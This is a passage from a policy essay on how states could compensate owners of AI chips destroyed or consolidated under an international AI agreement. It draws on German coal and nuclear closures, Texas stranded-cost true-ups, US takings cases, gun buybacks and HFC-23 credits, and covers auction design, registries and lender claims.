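US regulators faced a harder version of the problem in the 1990s, when they had to estimate plants' "stranded costs" before a competitive market existed. A plant's stranded cost is the amount by which its book value exceeds its market value. Many of the estimates were wrong. When utilities in New England and California began selling plants late in the decade, some of the coal and gas plants sold for more than their book value.

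Texas's 1999 restructuring law allowed for such errors. It let utilities start reducing their estimated stranded costs before competition began in 2002, but required the estimates to be corrected against market values, starting in 2004. Gas plants usually set the power price in Texas, so expensive gas makes coal and nuclear plants more valuable. In 2001, after gas prices had risen, the state utility commission used a model to forecast that the Houston utility would have no stranded costs, and ordered it to start returning money to customers.

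The true-up reversed that result. The utility, by then called CenterPoint, claimed $3.7 billion before interest, and in December 2004 the commission allowed about $2.3 billion. CenterPoint appealed, and after a Texas Supreme Court decision in 2011 it recovered about $1.7 billion more through bonds issued in 2012. The true-up corrected a very large error, but the dispute over the amount lasted longer than most AI chips stay in use.

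It also fixed the plants' value at a single point in time. CenterPoint agreed in 2004 to sell its generating business for about $3.65 billion. In 2005, after gas prices rose further, the buyers agreed to resell it for $5.8 billion plus about $2.5 billion of debt. Customers were still paying for stranded costs but got no share of the gain.

A law compensating chip owners would need to set the price source and the formula before any payment, and set a short deadline for appeals. Correcting the compensation several times using actual rents would also be safer than relying on one sale, because chip resale prices swing so much.

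### Are there forward prices for computing power?

The German method would suit computing power well if there were a good three-year futures market for it, because chips earn most of their remaining value soon. The next three years account for 78% of the residual value of the two-year-old H100s in the earlier example, but only 23% of that of a coal plant with 20 years left, valued at the same 6% discount rate. An assessor would therefore have to guess far less about the distant future for a chip than for a coal plant.

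Several indices now track chip rents, including a daily H100 index that the market-data company Silicon Data began publishing in 2025 and Sarı's index of posted prices. These show current rents, but valuing a claim requires rents for the next few years. Contracts that pay out according to a rent index, such as those developed by the start-up Ornn, could eventually supply them. The Commission, however, accepted German futures prices because the market was deep enough for producers to sell their planned output up to three years ahead. A compute market would have to be as deep before a state used it to settle claims worth billions.

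Companies could also manipulate posted rental prices. Many of those claiming compensation would post these prices themselves, and they would lose little by posting a high price that no customer pays.

For now, signed rental contracts are the best substitute. CoreWeave's contract for A100s until 2029 contains a forward price that binds both companies. A government could collect such contracts confidentially and work out a rough price for each type of chip in each future year. The assessor would have to adjust for differences in the contracts' size, length and included services.

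A contract's value also depends on the customer's ability to pay. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, points out that chipmakers and cloud companies are among the biggest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy chips and computing power from them. Trouble at one company could quickly spread to the others. An assessor should therefore discount a long contract with a customer that depends on its suppliers for funding, even if the agreed rent is high.

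### AI revenue and chip rent

A company that trains and sells AI models may argue that rent understates its loss, because it earned more from each chip than a landlord would. But its revenue is an unreliable basis for a claim. Ramzanali puts 2025 revenue at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, but by March 2026 the two companies had each reported annualised revenue of $19 billion. Annualised revenue is an unaudited figure that extrapolates recent sales to a full year, so it assumes that customers stay. An assessor who used Anthropic's annualised figure would start from nearly five times the revenue of one who used its 2025 total.

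An AI company could also lose a lot of revenue without losing much profit. In March 2026 Ramzanali cited forecasts in which OpenAI expected negative cash flow until 2030 and Anthropic expected a small profit no sooner than 2029. Revenue is growing so fast that these forecasts may be out of date. But if they are right, neither company would have much lost profit to claim over a three-year period like the one used for RWE, while a cloud company renting chips to them could claim its full margin.

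Market rent minus running cost is a better measure. It treats a company that uses its own chips the same as one that rents them out, and it stops the developer and the cloud company from both claiming for the same hour of computing. It leaves out the value of the developer's models, software and customers, all of which the developer may still have if it can rent permitted computing power elsewhere.

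### A boom and a bust

Nobody knows what rents will be, whichever measure the law uses. Ramzanali reports that J.P. Morgan's analysts think the AI industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify its planned investment, and that Bain's consultants think it needs $2 trillion. If the revenue does not arrive, Ramzanali expects that some companies that depend on the largest cloud companies' spending will fail, including firms that rent spare computing capacity to them.

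Suppose that in October 2026 a state destroys the 1,000 H100s from the earlier example, when they have three years left. Each chip would have rented for an average of $3.70 an hour in a boom, roughly the H100 rent of early 2025, or $1.00 in a bust, roughly the lowest A100 rent in 2026. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected rent is $2.35, the same as the contract rent in March 2026. With the earlier running cost, hours and discount rate, the owner loses $56 million in a boom and $10 million in a bust, or $33 million on average.

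The table compares a lump sum of $33 million with three versions of a true-up. All amounts are present values, so the state adds interest to later payments. The figures in brackets are the owner's gain or loss after compensation.

| Scheme | Payment in a boom | Payment in a bust | Average cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum of $33 million | $33 million (−23) | $33 million (+23) | $33 million |
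| $10 million now, full true-up | $56 million (0) | $10 million (0) | $33 million |
| $10 million now, true-up with a total cap of $45 million | $45 million (−11) | $10 million (0) | $28 million |
| $21 million now, true-up with a total cap of $45 million | $45 million (−11) | $21 million (+11) | $33 million |

A lump sum badly underpays the owner in a boom, and in a bust it pays more than three times what the chips would have earned. The full true-up removes both errors at the same average cost, but the state can't know its bill in advance. For a million such chips, the bill would differ by about $46 billion between boom and bust.

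A finance ministry would probably want a cap, as Germany did with LEAG. But a cap alone shifts $5 million of the expected loss to the owner here, because the owner misses the best outcomes and still bears the bad ones. The last scheme makes up for the cap with a larger guaranteed payment. It seems the best compromise, since neither side can lose more than $11 million and the owner receives more of the money upfront. Owners with debts would need that money early, because lenders will not wait three years to learn whether there was a boom.

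The state also has a reason to accept some of the risk. Ramzanali warns that an AI crash could spread to the wider economy, cutting household wealth and employment. With a lump sum, the government would overpay chip owners in those years. With a true-up, it would owe more when AI companies are doing well and can pay more tax.

All this depends on observing chip rents after the chips have gone. Germany will still have a power market when LEAG's last plant closes, and an agreement that moves or destroys only a small share of chips will likewise leave a rental market for the rest. But if an agreement shuts down most AI data centres, there may be no useful rent to observe, and the state would have to pay a lump sum based on prices from before the agreement instead.

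### The agreement changes the price

The claim is for what the destroyed chips would have earned without the agreement, which even a working rental market would not show. The lignite calculation needed a small correction for the same reason. Closing plants makes electricity scarcer, so prices would have been lower without the closures, by 1.7% in 2023 and 3.2% in 2026 by Germany's estimate. The Commission accepted the correction, which reduced the estimate of RWE's lost profits.

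Other policies affect the baseline too. Germany assumed that a temporary cap on power revenues would last until April 2024, but it ended in June 2023. For one 120-megawatt plant, this assumption alone lowered estimated lost profits by €181 million. Anyone assessing lost chip revenue would have to make similar assumptions about export controls or taxes that might have applied without the agreement.

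For chips, the correction could be large and go in either direction. A ban on large training runs removes some of their most valuable uses and lowers rents, but limits on new chips make existing ones scarcer and keep them useful for longer.

The same 1,000 H100s show how the two effects combine. Suppose that without an agreement their rent would have started at $2.35 and fallen by 18% a year, as A100 rents did, over the three years they had left. The chips would then have been worth $26 million. Now suppose that the agreement bans their best use, which cuts their rent by a quarter, but also limits new chips so tightly that the rent then stays level and the chips run for five more years instead of three. They are now worth $36 million. The two effects would cancel out if the agreement cut the rent by about 41% instead of a quarter. These assumptions are illustrative, but the example shows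 that a chip owner could gain from an agreement that looks like a heavy burden.

An owner whose chips the state destroys would therefore claim $36 million, their value under the agreement, while the state would offer $26 million. The lower figure is the better measure of what the agreement took from the owner, because the agreement itself added the other $10 million to the chips' value. Paying the lower figure also prevents a windfall for large companies. A company that owned 4,000 chips and lost 1,000 would lose $26 million but gain about $29 million on the remaining 3,000.

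Germany used a similar offset with RWE. In 2022 RWE agreed to close three large units in 2030 instead of 2038 and received no extra money. Germany argued that two older units would stay open 15 months longer while power prices were high, which would help make up for the loss. A state could likewise let a chip owner keep some chips running under favourable terms in return for giving up others.

The valuation must also use prices from before the agreement became likely. Futures prices from two weeks before closure were good enough for lignite because each closure had only a small effect on the market. Chip rents might already have changed a lot by two weeks before consolidation. Because negotiations between governments tend to leak, it would be better to use average rents over several months before the first official announcement.

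If a government went further and argued that, without the agreement, dangerous AI would eventually have destroyed the chips' value along with everything else, a court would be unlikely to accept that as a baseline. The danger may be the government's reason for signing, but buyers and lenders do not price chips that way.

### What US courts leave out

In the United States, an owner whose property the government takes is normally entitled to its fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. A chip restriction may not count as a taking, but if it does, the Supreme Court's rules on measuring value would exclude several things AI companies might want to claim.

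*Olson v. United States* (1934) excludes speculative value from compensation. The United States and Canada had agreed on how to regulate the level of the Lake of the Woods, and the United States had to pay owners whose shoreline would flood. The owners wanted a share of the land's value as a reservoir for power companies. The Court refused because no private buyer had a reasonable prospect of assembling the whole shoreline. An owner can claim for a future use only if it is reasonably probable. By the same reasoning, someone with 1,000 chips could not claim a share of the profit from a training run on 100,000 chips without showing that someone was likely to assemble the larger cluster. Revenue from an AI product that does not exist yet would also be difficult to claim, while a signed rental contract would be good evidence for a claim.

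In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took a family's land in Maryland for a weapons proving ground. The family grew and canned a special grade of corn there and could not find other suitable land, so the business ended. The Supreme Court held that the government owed them for the land but not for the business. The same rule would apply to an AI start-up that lost its chips and then its customers. The Court made a partial exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), after the Army had taken over a laundry for several years during the war. Because the government had temporarily taken over the business as a going concern, the owner could also claim for the loss in value of its customer routes. A state that took over a data centre and ran it might therefore owe more than one that destroyed the chips.

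*United States v. Cors* (1949) is the case closest to the baseline problem. The government requisitioned a steam tug during the Second World War, when its own demand for tugs had pushed up prices. It offered $9,000, but a lower court awarded $15,500. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the owner could not claim the increase that the government's demand had created. An agreement that limits new chips raises prices by restricting supply rather than increasing demand, but a court applying the same reasoning would probably lean towards the example's $26 million rather than its $36 million.

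The objection to these rules is that they can leave owners unable to replace what they have lost, as when someone receives $26 million for chips that would cost $36 million to replace with equivalents. The Court accepted this kind of shortfall in *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), where a church organisation wanted about $5.8 million to replace its summer camps but was awarded their market value of $740,000. Market value also excludes any extra value the property had to its owner, which could be considerable for an AI company in the middle of a training run.

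Price controls could widen the gap. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Court allowed the government to pay the wartime ceiling price for requisitioned pepper, although the owner wanted to hold it for a better price after the war. A government that capped chip rents and later took the chips might try to pay only the capped value. Owners could argue against this if the cap and the taking were parts of the same programme, because the Court said in *United States v. Miller* (1943) that a project's own effect on prices should not count. They would be much safer if the law set a valuation date before both.

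These rules set a minimum, and Congress can pay more. It could cover moving costs and lost business, as Germany covered staff and mining costs for LEAG. It could also provide time on permitted chips in a monitored data centre to owners who need computing power more than cash. This would replace their lost computing power even if chip prices had risen far above the compensation.

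## Auctions and buybacks for assets that can be hidden

A government that doesn't trust its forecast of owners' lost income can instead ask them what they would accept. Germany did this with its hard-coal plants, and in the early rounds it paid most winning bidders far less than the legal maximum. An owner who turned down the money could keep running the plant for a while but could not hide it. A chip owner can hide the chips or sell them abroad, so any payment has to match what the owner could gain by doing so.

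### How the hard-coal auctions worked

The Bundestag's coal phase-out law, the *Kohleausstiegsgesetz* (2020), limits coal capacity on the German power market to 30 gigawatts at the end of 2022, 17 in 2030 and none by the end of 2038. The network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, held auctions to reduce hard coal and small lignite plants to their share of these limits. An operator offered a whole plant and named a price per megawatt to stop burning coal in it. Each winner received the price it bid, but the regulator treated any bid above the legal ceiling as a bid at the ceiling.

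When operators offered more capacity than the regulator wanted, the regulator divided each bid by the plant's average yearly carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt over the previous three years, and accepted bids from the lowest result upwards. Suppose one owner bids €60,000 per megawatt for a plant that emits 4,000 tonnes per megawatt a year, and another bids €50,000 per megawatt for a plant that emits 2,000. The first bid comes to €15 per tonne of yearly emissions and the second to €25, so the higher bid wins. From the second round, the regulator also added a surcharge in the ranking for plants the grid needed, since they would probably have to stay available as paid reserves.

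| Round | Capacity sought | Capacity that won | Ceiling per MW | Winning bids per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 4,000 MW | 4,788 MW | €165,000 | €6,047 to €150,000 |
| 2 (2021) | 1,500 MW | 1,514 MW | €155,000 | €0 to €59,000 |
| 3 (2021) | 2,481 MW | 2,133 MW | €155,000 | €0 to €155,000 |
| 4 (2021) | 433 MW | 532 MW | €116,000 | €75,000 to €116,000 |
| 7 (2023) | 542 MW | about 280 MW | €89,000 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

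The fourth-round figures come from Clean Energy Wire, and the ceilings come from the 2020 law. The regulator's totals for all seven rounds imply that the fifth and sixth together sought about 1,900 megawatts and bought about 1,500, so at least one missed its target.

Competition made a large difference to the price. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that the highest winning bid in the second round was little more than a third of the ceiling. In the third round, three months later, operators offered 14% less capacity than the regulator wanted, so every bidder won, including those who had asked for the ceiling price. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) gives an average price of €102,799 per megawatt. That was 55% more than the average of €66,259 in the first round, which had attracted plenty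 of bids, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Different plants took part, so competition may not explain the whole increase.

At first, any shortfall was added to the next round. From the round for 2024 on, the regulator instead had to order the oldest plants on its list to stop burning coal, with 30 months' notice and no payment. The threat of an order also affected owners who had not yet received one. Business Recorder's *Germany awards second round of permits to close hard coal plants* attributes the low bids of early 2021 to the end of compensation after 2027, which made operators afraid of losing out to competitors.

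In the last round, bids fell 262 megawatts short, and the regulator ordered HLB7, a plant of nearly 780 megawatts owned by the utility EnBW, to close without payment, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). On these figures, any valid bid for HLB7 would have won, because the other bids did not fill the round. A bid at the ceiling price would have brought EnBW about €69 million. Over the seven rounds, 41 facilities with 10.7 gigawatts of capacity won payment, and the regulator ordered three others, with 1.4 gigawatts, to close without any.

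Since then, hard-coal capacity has fallen faster than the law requires. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Hintergrund 2026* (2026) counts 7,817 megawatts towards the 2029 limit of 9,914. Under the law, the regulator orders no closures for a year when capacity is already below the limit.

### What the auctions relied on

The regulator knew what it was buying because the law required it to publish a list of every licensed hard-coal plant, with its name, address, fuel and capacity, and gave operators two weeks to correct the entries. A later list ranked the plants by age, so every owner could see how soon it might be ordered to close a plant without compensation.

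No list of AI chips is comparable to the lists of power plants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it can trace far more to an owner. They think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites can find the largest data centres. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, it is unclear whether data centres with 1,000 chips can be found, and clusters below 100 would probably be quite difficult to find. A government could list the large data centres quickly, but its list would be least complete for the owners it most needed to reach.

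An auction also needs enough owners who bid independently. The German law excluded bidders who had agreed on prices with one another, and the first and third rounds each had eleven winning bids. The regulator could usually do without any single plant, because it wanted only part of the fleet in each round. A few companies own a large share of AI chips. If a government had to buy 95% of the chips in a country, any owner with more than 5% could demand the maximum price, because the government could not reach its target without that owner.

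The coal target came in stages, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever plant emits it, so it made sense to buy the cheapest reductions first and leave the rest for later. The lowest bids for chips would mostly come from owners of old or idle hardware who have no interest in secret AI training. Someone planning a prohibited project would ask for a very high price or not bid at all.

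An auction that bought 95% of the coal capacity would have been a great success, but buying 95% of AI chips could still leave enough to defeat a security agreement. If an auction removed 950,000 of a million H100s, someone who linked the other 50,000 efficiently could reach the prohibited training scale of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours, on the assumptions behind the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold.

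Finally, nobody could build a coal plant just to collect the payment. The law banned new plants unless they had a permit by 29 January 2020, the day the cabinet adopted the bill and about five months before parliament passed it. A plant also takes years to plan and build, whereas a dealer can buy chips in another country and have them delivered within months. If the state pays $33,000 for an H100 that costs $25,000 abroad, someone who imports 1,000 of them earns $8 million before shipping costs, and the state has bought chips that would not otherwise have been in the country.

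### When an owner gives up a chip

An owner who keeps a chip secretly either gets away with it or is caught. With probability 1 − q, the owner keeps its covert value U, which is what the chip earns in secret or fetches on the black market. With probability q, the owner loses the chip and pays a penalty F. An owner who cares only about the average outcome will therefore surrender the chip if the payment P satisfies:

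P ≥ (1 − q) × U − q × F

Suppose U is $33,000, the average value in October 2026 of one of the H100s from the earlier example. With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of $100,000 per chip, an owner who hides a chip expects to keep $26,400 of value and lose $20,000 in penalties, so a payment of $6,400 would be enough. But a ban on buying chips could make hidden ones scarcer and more valuable, so the last column of the table doubles U. The penalties and probabilities are illustrative.

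| Chance of detection | U = $33,000, no penalty | U = $33,000, F = $100,000 | U = $66,000, F = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $31,350 | $26,350 | $57,700 |
| 20% | $26,400 | $6,400 | $32,800 |
| 50% | $16,500 | $0 | $0 |

Paying the chip's fair value of $33,000 is enough to get the owner to surrender it in every case except one. When the black market doubles the chip's value and the chance of detection is only 5%, the owner would want nearly $25,000 more. A higher payment is a poor remedy, because the state would have to offer it to everyone, including owners who would have surrendered their chips for much less. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 20% would make $33,000 enough in this case too.

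The formula also explains why Germany could close plants without paying. For a coal plant, q is nearly 100%, so the condition becomes P ≥ −F, and the owner obeys even if the payment is zero. The same is true of a data centre with 100,000 chips. For 20 chips in an office basement, q may be very low unless someone has a record of the sale. Small owners must therefore be offered the most to surrender their chips, although their chips are worth no more than anyone else's.

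Real owners do not all calculate like this. Many would comply simply because the law requires it, and a company that sells to the public has a reputation to protect. But a penalty of $100,000 per chip means little to a start-up with no assets, though a prison sentence for its directors would matter. A covert project backed by a government may value its chips so highly that it would refuse any realistic payment. Buybacks can reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to search for, but inspectors would still have to search for the rest.

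### What three countries learned from buying back guns

Guns are a closer precedent than power plants for property that is small and easy to move. Governments have bought back hundreds of thousands of guns after a ban, usually without knowing how many existed.

Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996. In a year-long buyback that began that autumn, owners handed in about 640,000 guns and received about A$304 million, or roughly A$475 per gun. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) estimated that the buyback collected about a fifth of all civilian guns. Nobody knows what share of the banned guns was handed in, because several states had not registered rifles and shotguns. The title of their study, *Australia: A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns*, points to a problem that chip auctions share, because the people most willing to sell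 are seldom the most dangerous owners.

Many Australians used the buyback money to buy guns that were still legal. Chip owners would likewise spend their compensation on new chips if they could, so a buyback reduces the total number of chips only if the agreement also limits production and imports.

New Zealand acted faster, announcing a ban six days after the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch. That same afternoon, the government restricted sales of the weapons it meant to prohibit so that people could not stock up before the law passed. The buyback ended that December and used a public list with a base price for each model. Owners received 95% of the base price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition.

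In New Zealand's gun buyback, owners surrendered or modified about 61,000 guns, and the state paid them about NZ$120 million, including payments for parts. Earlier estimates of the number of newly prohibited guns ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so compliance could have been anywhere from about a quarter to almost complete. The Auditor-General could not determine the rate because the country had no gun register until 2023. The Auditor-General expected administration to cost up to NZ$35 million, which was nearly twice the police's first estimate and more than NZ$500 per gun.

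A price list by model and condition would suit chips. There are fewer common models of AI chip than of rifle, and a technician can test whether a chip works instead of judging its appearance. The test is worth doing because otherwise owners would hand in broken chips and claim the price of working ones. Administration at New Zealand's cost per gun would add only a percent or two to the cost of buying a $33,000 chip.

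Canada's gun buyback shows the risk of delay. Canada banned about 1,500 models of firearm in May 2020 but did not start collecting them from businesses until late 2024. Businesses gave up more than 12,000 guns for about C$22 million. A pilot for individual owners in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, in autumn 2025 collected only 25 of the roughly 200 guns expected. The government then opened a national declaration period from January to March 2026, with about C$250 million to pay for some 136,000 guns. It told owners that it would pay them in the order in which they declared, as long as money was available.

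Estimates of how many guns the Canadian ban covers differ as widely as they did in New Zealand. In 2021 the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who estimates the cost of government programmes for parliament, cited figures of about 150,000 from the public safety department and 518,000 from the industry. Canada had abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012. The government also extended its amnesty several times, including in 2025, to October 2026, so owners had little reason to hurry. A delay that long would take up most of an AI chip's earning life, and the owner might be using the chip in secret throughout.

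### Chips already move in secret

Guns earn their owners little, whereas an AI chip can bring in thousands of dollars a year. US restrictions on exporting chips to China have already created a black market. Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

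Court cases show how people hide chips. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand that included about 400 A100s. In December, they announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at 2025 prices. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

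A case from March 2026 is more worrying for a buyback. Prosecutors allege that three people connected with a US server maker used a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion of servers, to divert many of them to China. They allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers so that auditors would count as many servers as they expected. An owner could use the same trick to sell real chips on the black market and hand in fakes for compensation. Inspectors would have to run each chip, or at least a random sample, before the owner was paid.

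The prosecutions don't give a value for q, because nobody knows how many smugglers avoided being caught. They do show that some people will risk years in prison for the profit on a few hundred chips, and that the relevant value of U may be the price in another country. If one state in an agreement pays $33,000 for a chip while buyers elsewhere offer $50,000, chips will leave the country, and if it pays more than those buyers, chips will come in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats preventing smuggling as a requirement for verifying where chips are by physical inspection. A payment scheme depends just as much on preventing it.

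### HFC-23 credits

Paying people to destroy something can also encourage them to make more of it. This happened under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations programme that let companies in developing countries earn carbon credits for cutting emissions and sell those credits to buyers in richer countries. Some of the cheapest credits came from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from the manufacture of the refrigerant HCFC-22. The programme counted one tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

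A factory might produce about 30 kilograms of HFC-23 with each tonne of refrigerant. Destroying that HFC-23 earned around 350 carbon credits, worth €3,500 at an illustrative price of €10 each. In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, Wara (2007) calculated that manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits would cost buyers €4.7 billion, while the equipment to destroy the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

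The programme's administrators had anticipated this danger. Only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part, and the rules capped the output for which they could claim credits. The cut-off stopped people from building factories to earn credits, but existing factories could still adjust their production. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives under the Clean Development Mechanism*, found that some factories generated less of the waste gas while they could not claim credits for it and more once they could. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

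Chips would create a similar temptation, because the most advanced ones sell for several times what they cost to manufacture. If a scheme had a standing offer to buy and destroy them at market price, the manufacturer would profit from making more chips to sell to it. Repair shops could also get discarded chips working just long enough to pass the test. To avoid repeating the HFC-23 mistake, a scheme should pay only for specific chips, identified by serial number, that were working in the country on a fixed earlier date, rather than for any chip that someone brings in.

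### Which remedies fit chips

A registry would help most, because it raises the chance of detection without requiring anyone to find the chip. If the registry lists 20 serial numbers under a company's name, inspectors can ask to see those chips, and the company has to explain any it cannot produce. If this raises q from 5% to 50%, the payment needed for surrender in the last column of the earlier table drops from $57,700 to nothing. The law would have to require owners to report thefts and losses promptly, or owners would routinely claim that missing chips had been stolen.

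The supply chain makes such a registry feasible for new chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through this supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Existing chips are harder to register, but the state can start from the sales records of manufacturers and distributors and ask each buyer what happened to the chips. Chips that were resold several times, or smuggled years ago, would still be missing from the registry.

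The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website call for states to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They stop short of registering every chip, on the grounds that few loose chips are likely to be unaccounted for once states have catalogued the larger clusters. The Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A would require buyers to register with the government and get permission to resell, and compares these rules to those for controlled medicines. Plan A's stricter rules would serve a compensation scheme better, because most of the uncertainty arises when chips change hands. Governments should also start the registry well before they discuss buying chips, while owners have less reason to hide them.

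An early cut-off date fits chips too, but paying nothing for chips bought after that date, as in the coal version, gives their owners a strong reason to hide them. With a covert value of $66,000 and a penalty of $100,000, an unpaid owner surrenders a chip only if the chance of detection is at least 40%. The state could instead refund what the owner paid for a late chip, as confirmed by manufacturer or distributor records, up to the list price. Someone who bought a chip for $25,000 to collect $33,000 would then make no profit. The refund would also lower the chance of detection needed for surrender to about 25%.

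A falling price list for chips would need to drop faster than the ceiling in Germany's coal auctions, which fell by 46% in about three years. At the 2026 contract rent, an H100 earns its owner about $1,000 a month after running costs. If owners may use their chips until the final deadline, the price has to fall by more than that each month, or they will wait. However, a price below fair value would penalize owners who had broken no law. The state could avoid this by adding a bonus for early surrender to the fair value. It could pay $39,000 in the first month, $37,000 in the second, $35,000 in the third and $33,000 in the fourth, which roughly fits the 120 days in the MIRI draft. The bonus would cost at most $6 billion per million chips, and inspectors would learn sooner from early surrenders where to look for the rest.

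The compulsory backstop suits large data centres almost exactly as it suited HLB7, because their owners cannot hide them and know that refusing an offer will lead to an order. But the state can order only owners it has identified, so for small clusters a backstop depends on the registry. Germany's rule that late closures earn nothing is also riskier for chips, since it would give anyone who missed the deadline a reason to stay hidden. An order that paid fair value without the bonus would still encourage owners to accept an offer, without giving latecomers that reason to hide.

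Auctions could still decide which large data centres switch off first if an agreement reduces computing capacity in stages. The government could rank bids as Germany did, but divide each bid by the computing capacity it removes instead of by carbon dioxide. If one company asks $9,000 for each A100, which has about a third of the capacity of an H100, and another asks $25,000 for each H100, the A100s cost $27,000 per H100-equivalent, so the government should buy the H100s. It should also keep each round small enough to fill without the largest owner. Otherwise that owner can bid the ceiling price, as some German operators did in the third round.

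## Who is paid and who pays when chips are owned across borders

Germany knew exactly whom to pay when it settled with its nuclear operators in 2021, because every reactor had a licensed operator and only four companies had claims. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, all from the federal budget. German taxpayers also paid for the coal closures, while US electricity customers paid for restructuring through their bills. In each case, a government changed the rules for plants on its own territory, and the cost fell on people who lived there.

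An AI chip's owner, lender and user may be in different countries, so a compensation law has to specify which of them receives the money, and an international agreement has to specify which country provides it.

### Who has a claim on one cluster

In March 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave arranged a loan of up to $8.5 billion to buy AI chips. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, calls it the first chip-backed financing with an investment-grade rating, which means rating agencies consider default unlikely. Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) reports that a subsidiary CoreWeave set up for the deal owns the chips and owes the debt, and that Meta has contracted for the computing capacity. Meta's payments should repay the loan by 2032, but Meta owes them only if the capacity is available. According to Converge Digest's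 *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*, the loan is non-recourse, so the lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but not CoreWeave's other assets.

| Party | What it holds | What it could lose if a state destroyed the chips |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's subsidiary | Title to the chips | Their residual value |
| Lenders | A claim on the chips and on the Meta contract | Any debt that the compensation does not cover |
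| CoreWeave | The subsidiary | The profit left after the loan is repaid |
| Meta | The right to use the capacity | The saving, if its contract price is below the market rent |
| Landlord, if CoreWeave leases the building | A lease | Rent until a new tenant arrives |
| Host state | The power to tax and regulate | Tax revenue |

Many AI developers are in Meta's position. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other developer, but it owns very few of them. A law that paid only chip owners would give OpenAI almost nothing. That is mostly fair, because a developer that loses rented chips also stops paying rent. But a developer that paid in advance, or signed before rents rose, loses money, and the law should let it claim part of the compensation.

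Chip-backed lending has grown quickly. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, according to an analysis published by Chicago Booth, a business school. In October 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, arranged a single deal worth $40 billion according to Miller (2026), in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*, or up to $44 billion according to other reports. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* reports that $466 billion of AI-related debt was issued in the first nine months of 2026, but this includes debt for data centres and other borrowing.

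Lenders are often in a different country from the chips. Chuang and Liu report in *Banks chase risky chip loans* that Singapore's United Overseas Bank and four other banks underwrote a $3.1 billion loan for Zankore, a data centre operator in Indonesia. If Indonesia switched off those chips, much of the loss could fall on foreign banks. Lenders may also have rival claims to the same payment. According to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that companies may pledge the same asset more than once.

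Loan terms can also conflict with a government order to consolidate chips. Some of SpaceX's creditors wanted to stop it from launching chips pledged as collateral into orbit, where the creditors could never recover them, according to UA.News' *SpaceX creditors sought ban on launching pledged chips into space*. If a loan forbids moving the chips, the lender could declare a default when the owner moves them under such an order. The law would need to override such clauses when it requires a move.

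### When the loan is larger than the chips' value

Suppose a subsidiary like CoreWeave's owns the 1,000 H100s from the earlier examples. In March 2026, it took out a $35 million non-recourse loan against the chips, which an assessor using current rents would then have valued at $39 million. By October it still owes $32 million, but the market now expects rents to fall by 18% a year, so the chips' residual value is only $26 million. The state destroys the chips and pays $26 million.

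| Rule | Lender receives | Owner receives | Lender's loss | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the owner, who keeps the money | $0 | $26 million | $32 million | $26 million |
| Pay the lender first | $26 million | $0 | $6 million | $26 million |
| Reserve 5% for the owner, then pay the lender | $24.7 million | $1.3 million | $7.3 million | $26 million |
| Repay the whole loan | $32 million | $0 | $0 | $32 million |

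A law that just says "pay the owner" could lead to the first rule, even though that rule looks absurd. Lenders normally have a contractual right to compensation paid for their collateral, but by the time they enforce it, the owner may have moved the money abroad. The state can prevent this by paying into an account from which neither the owner nor the lender can withdraw alone.

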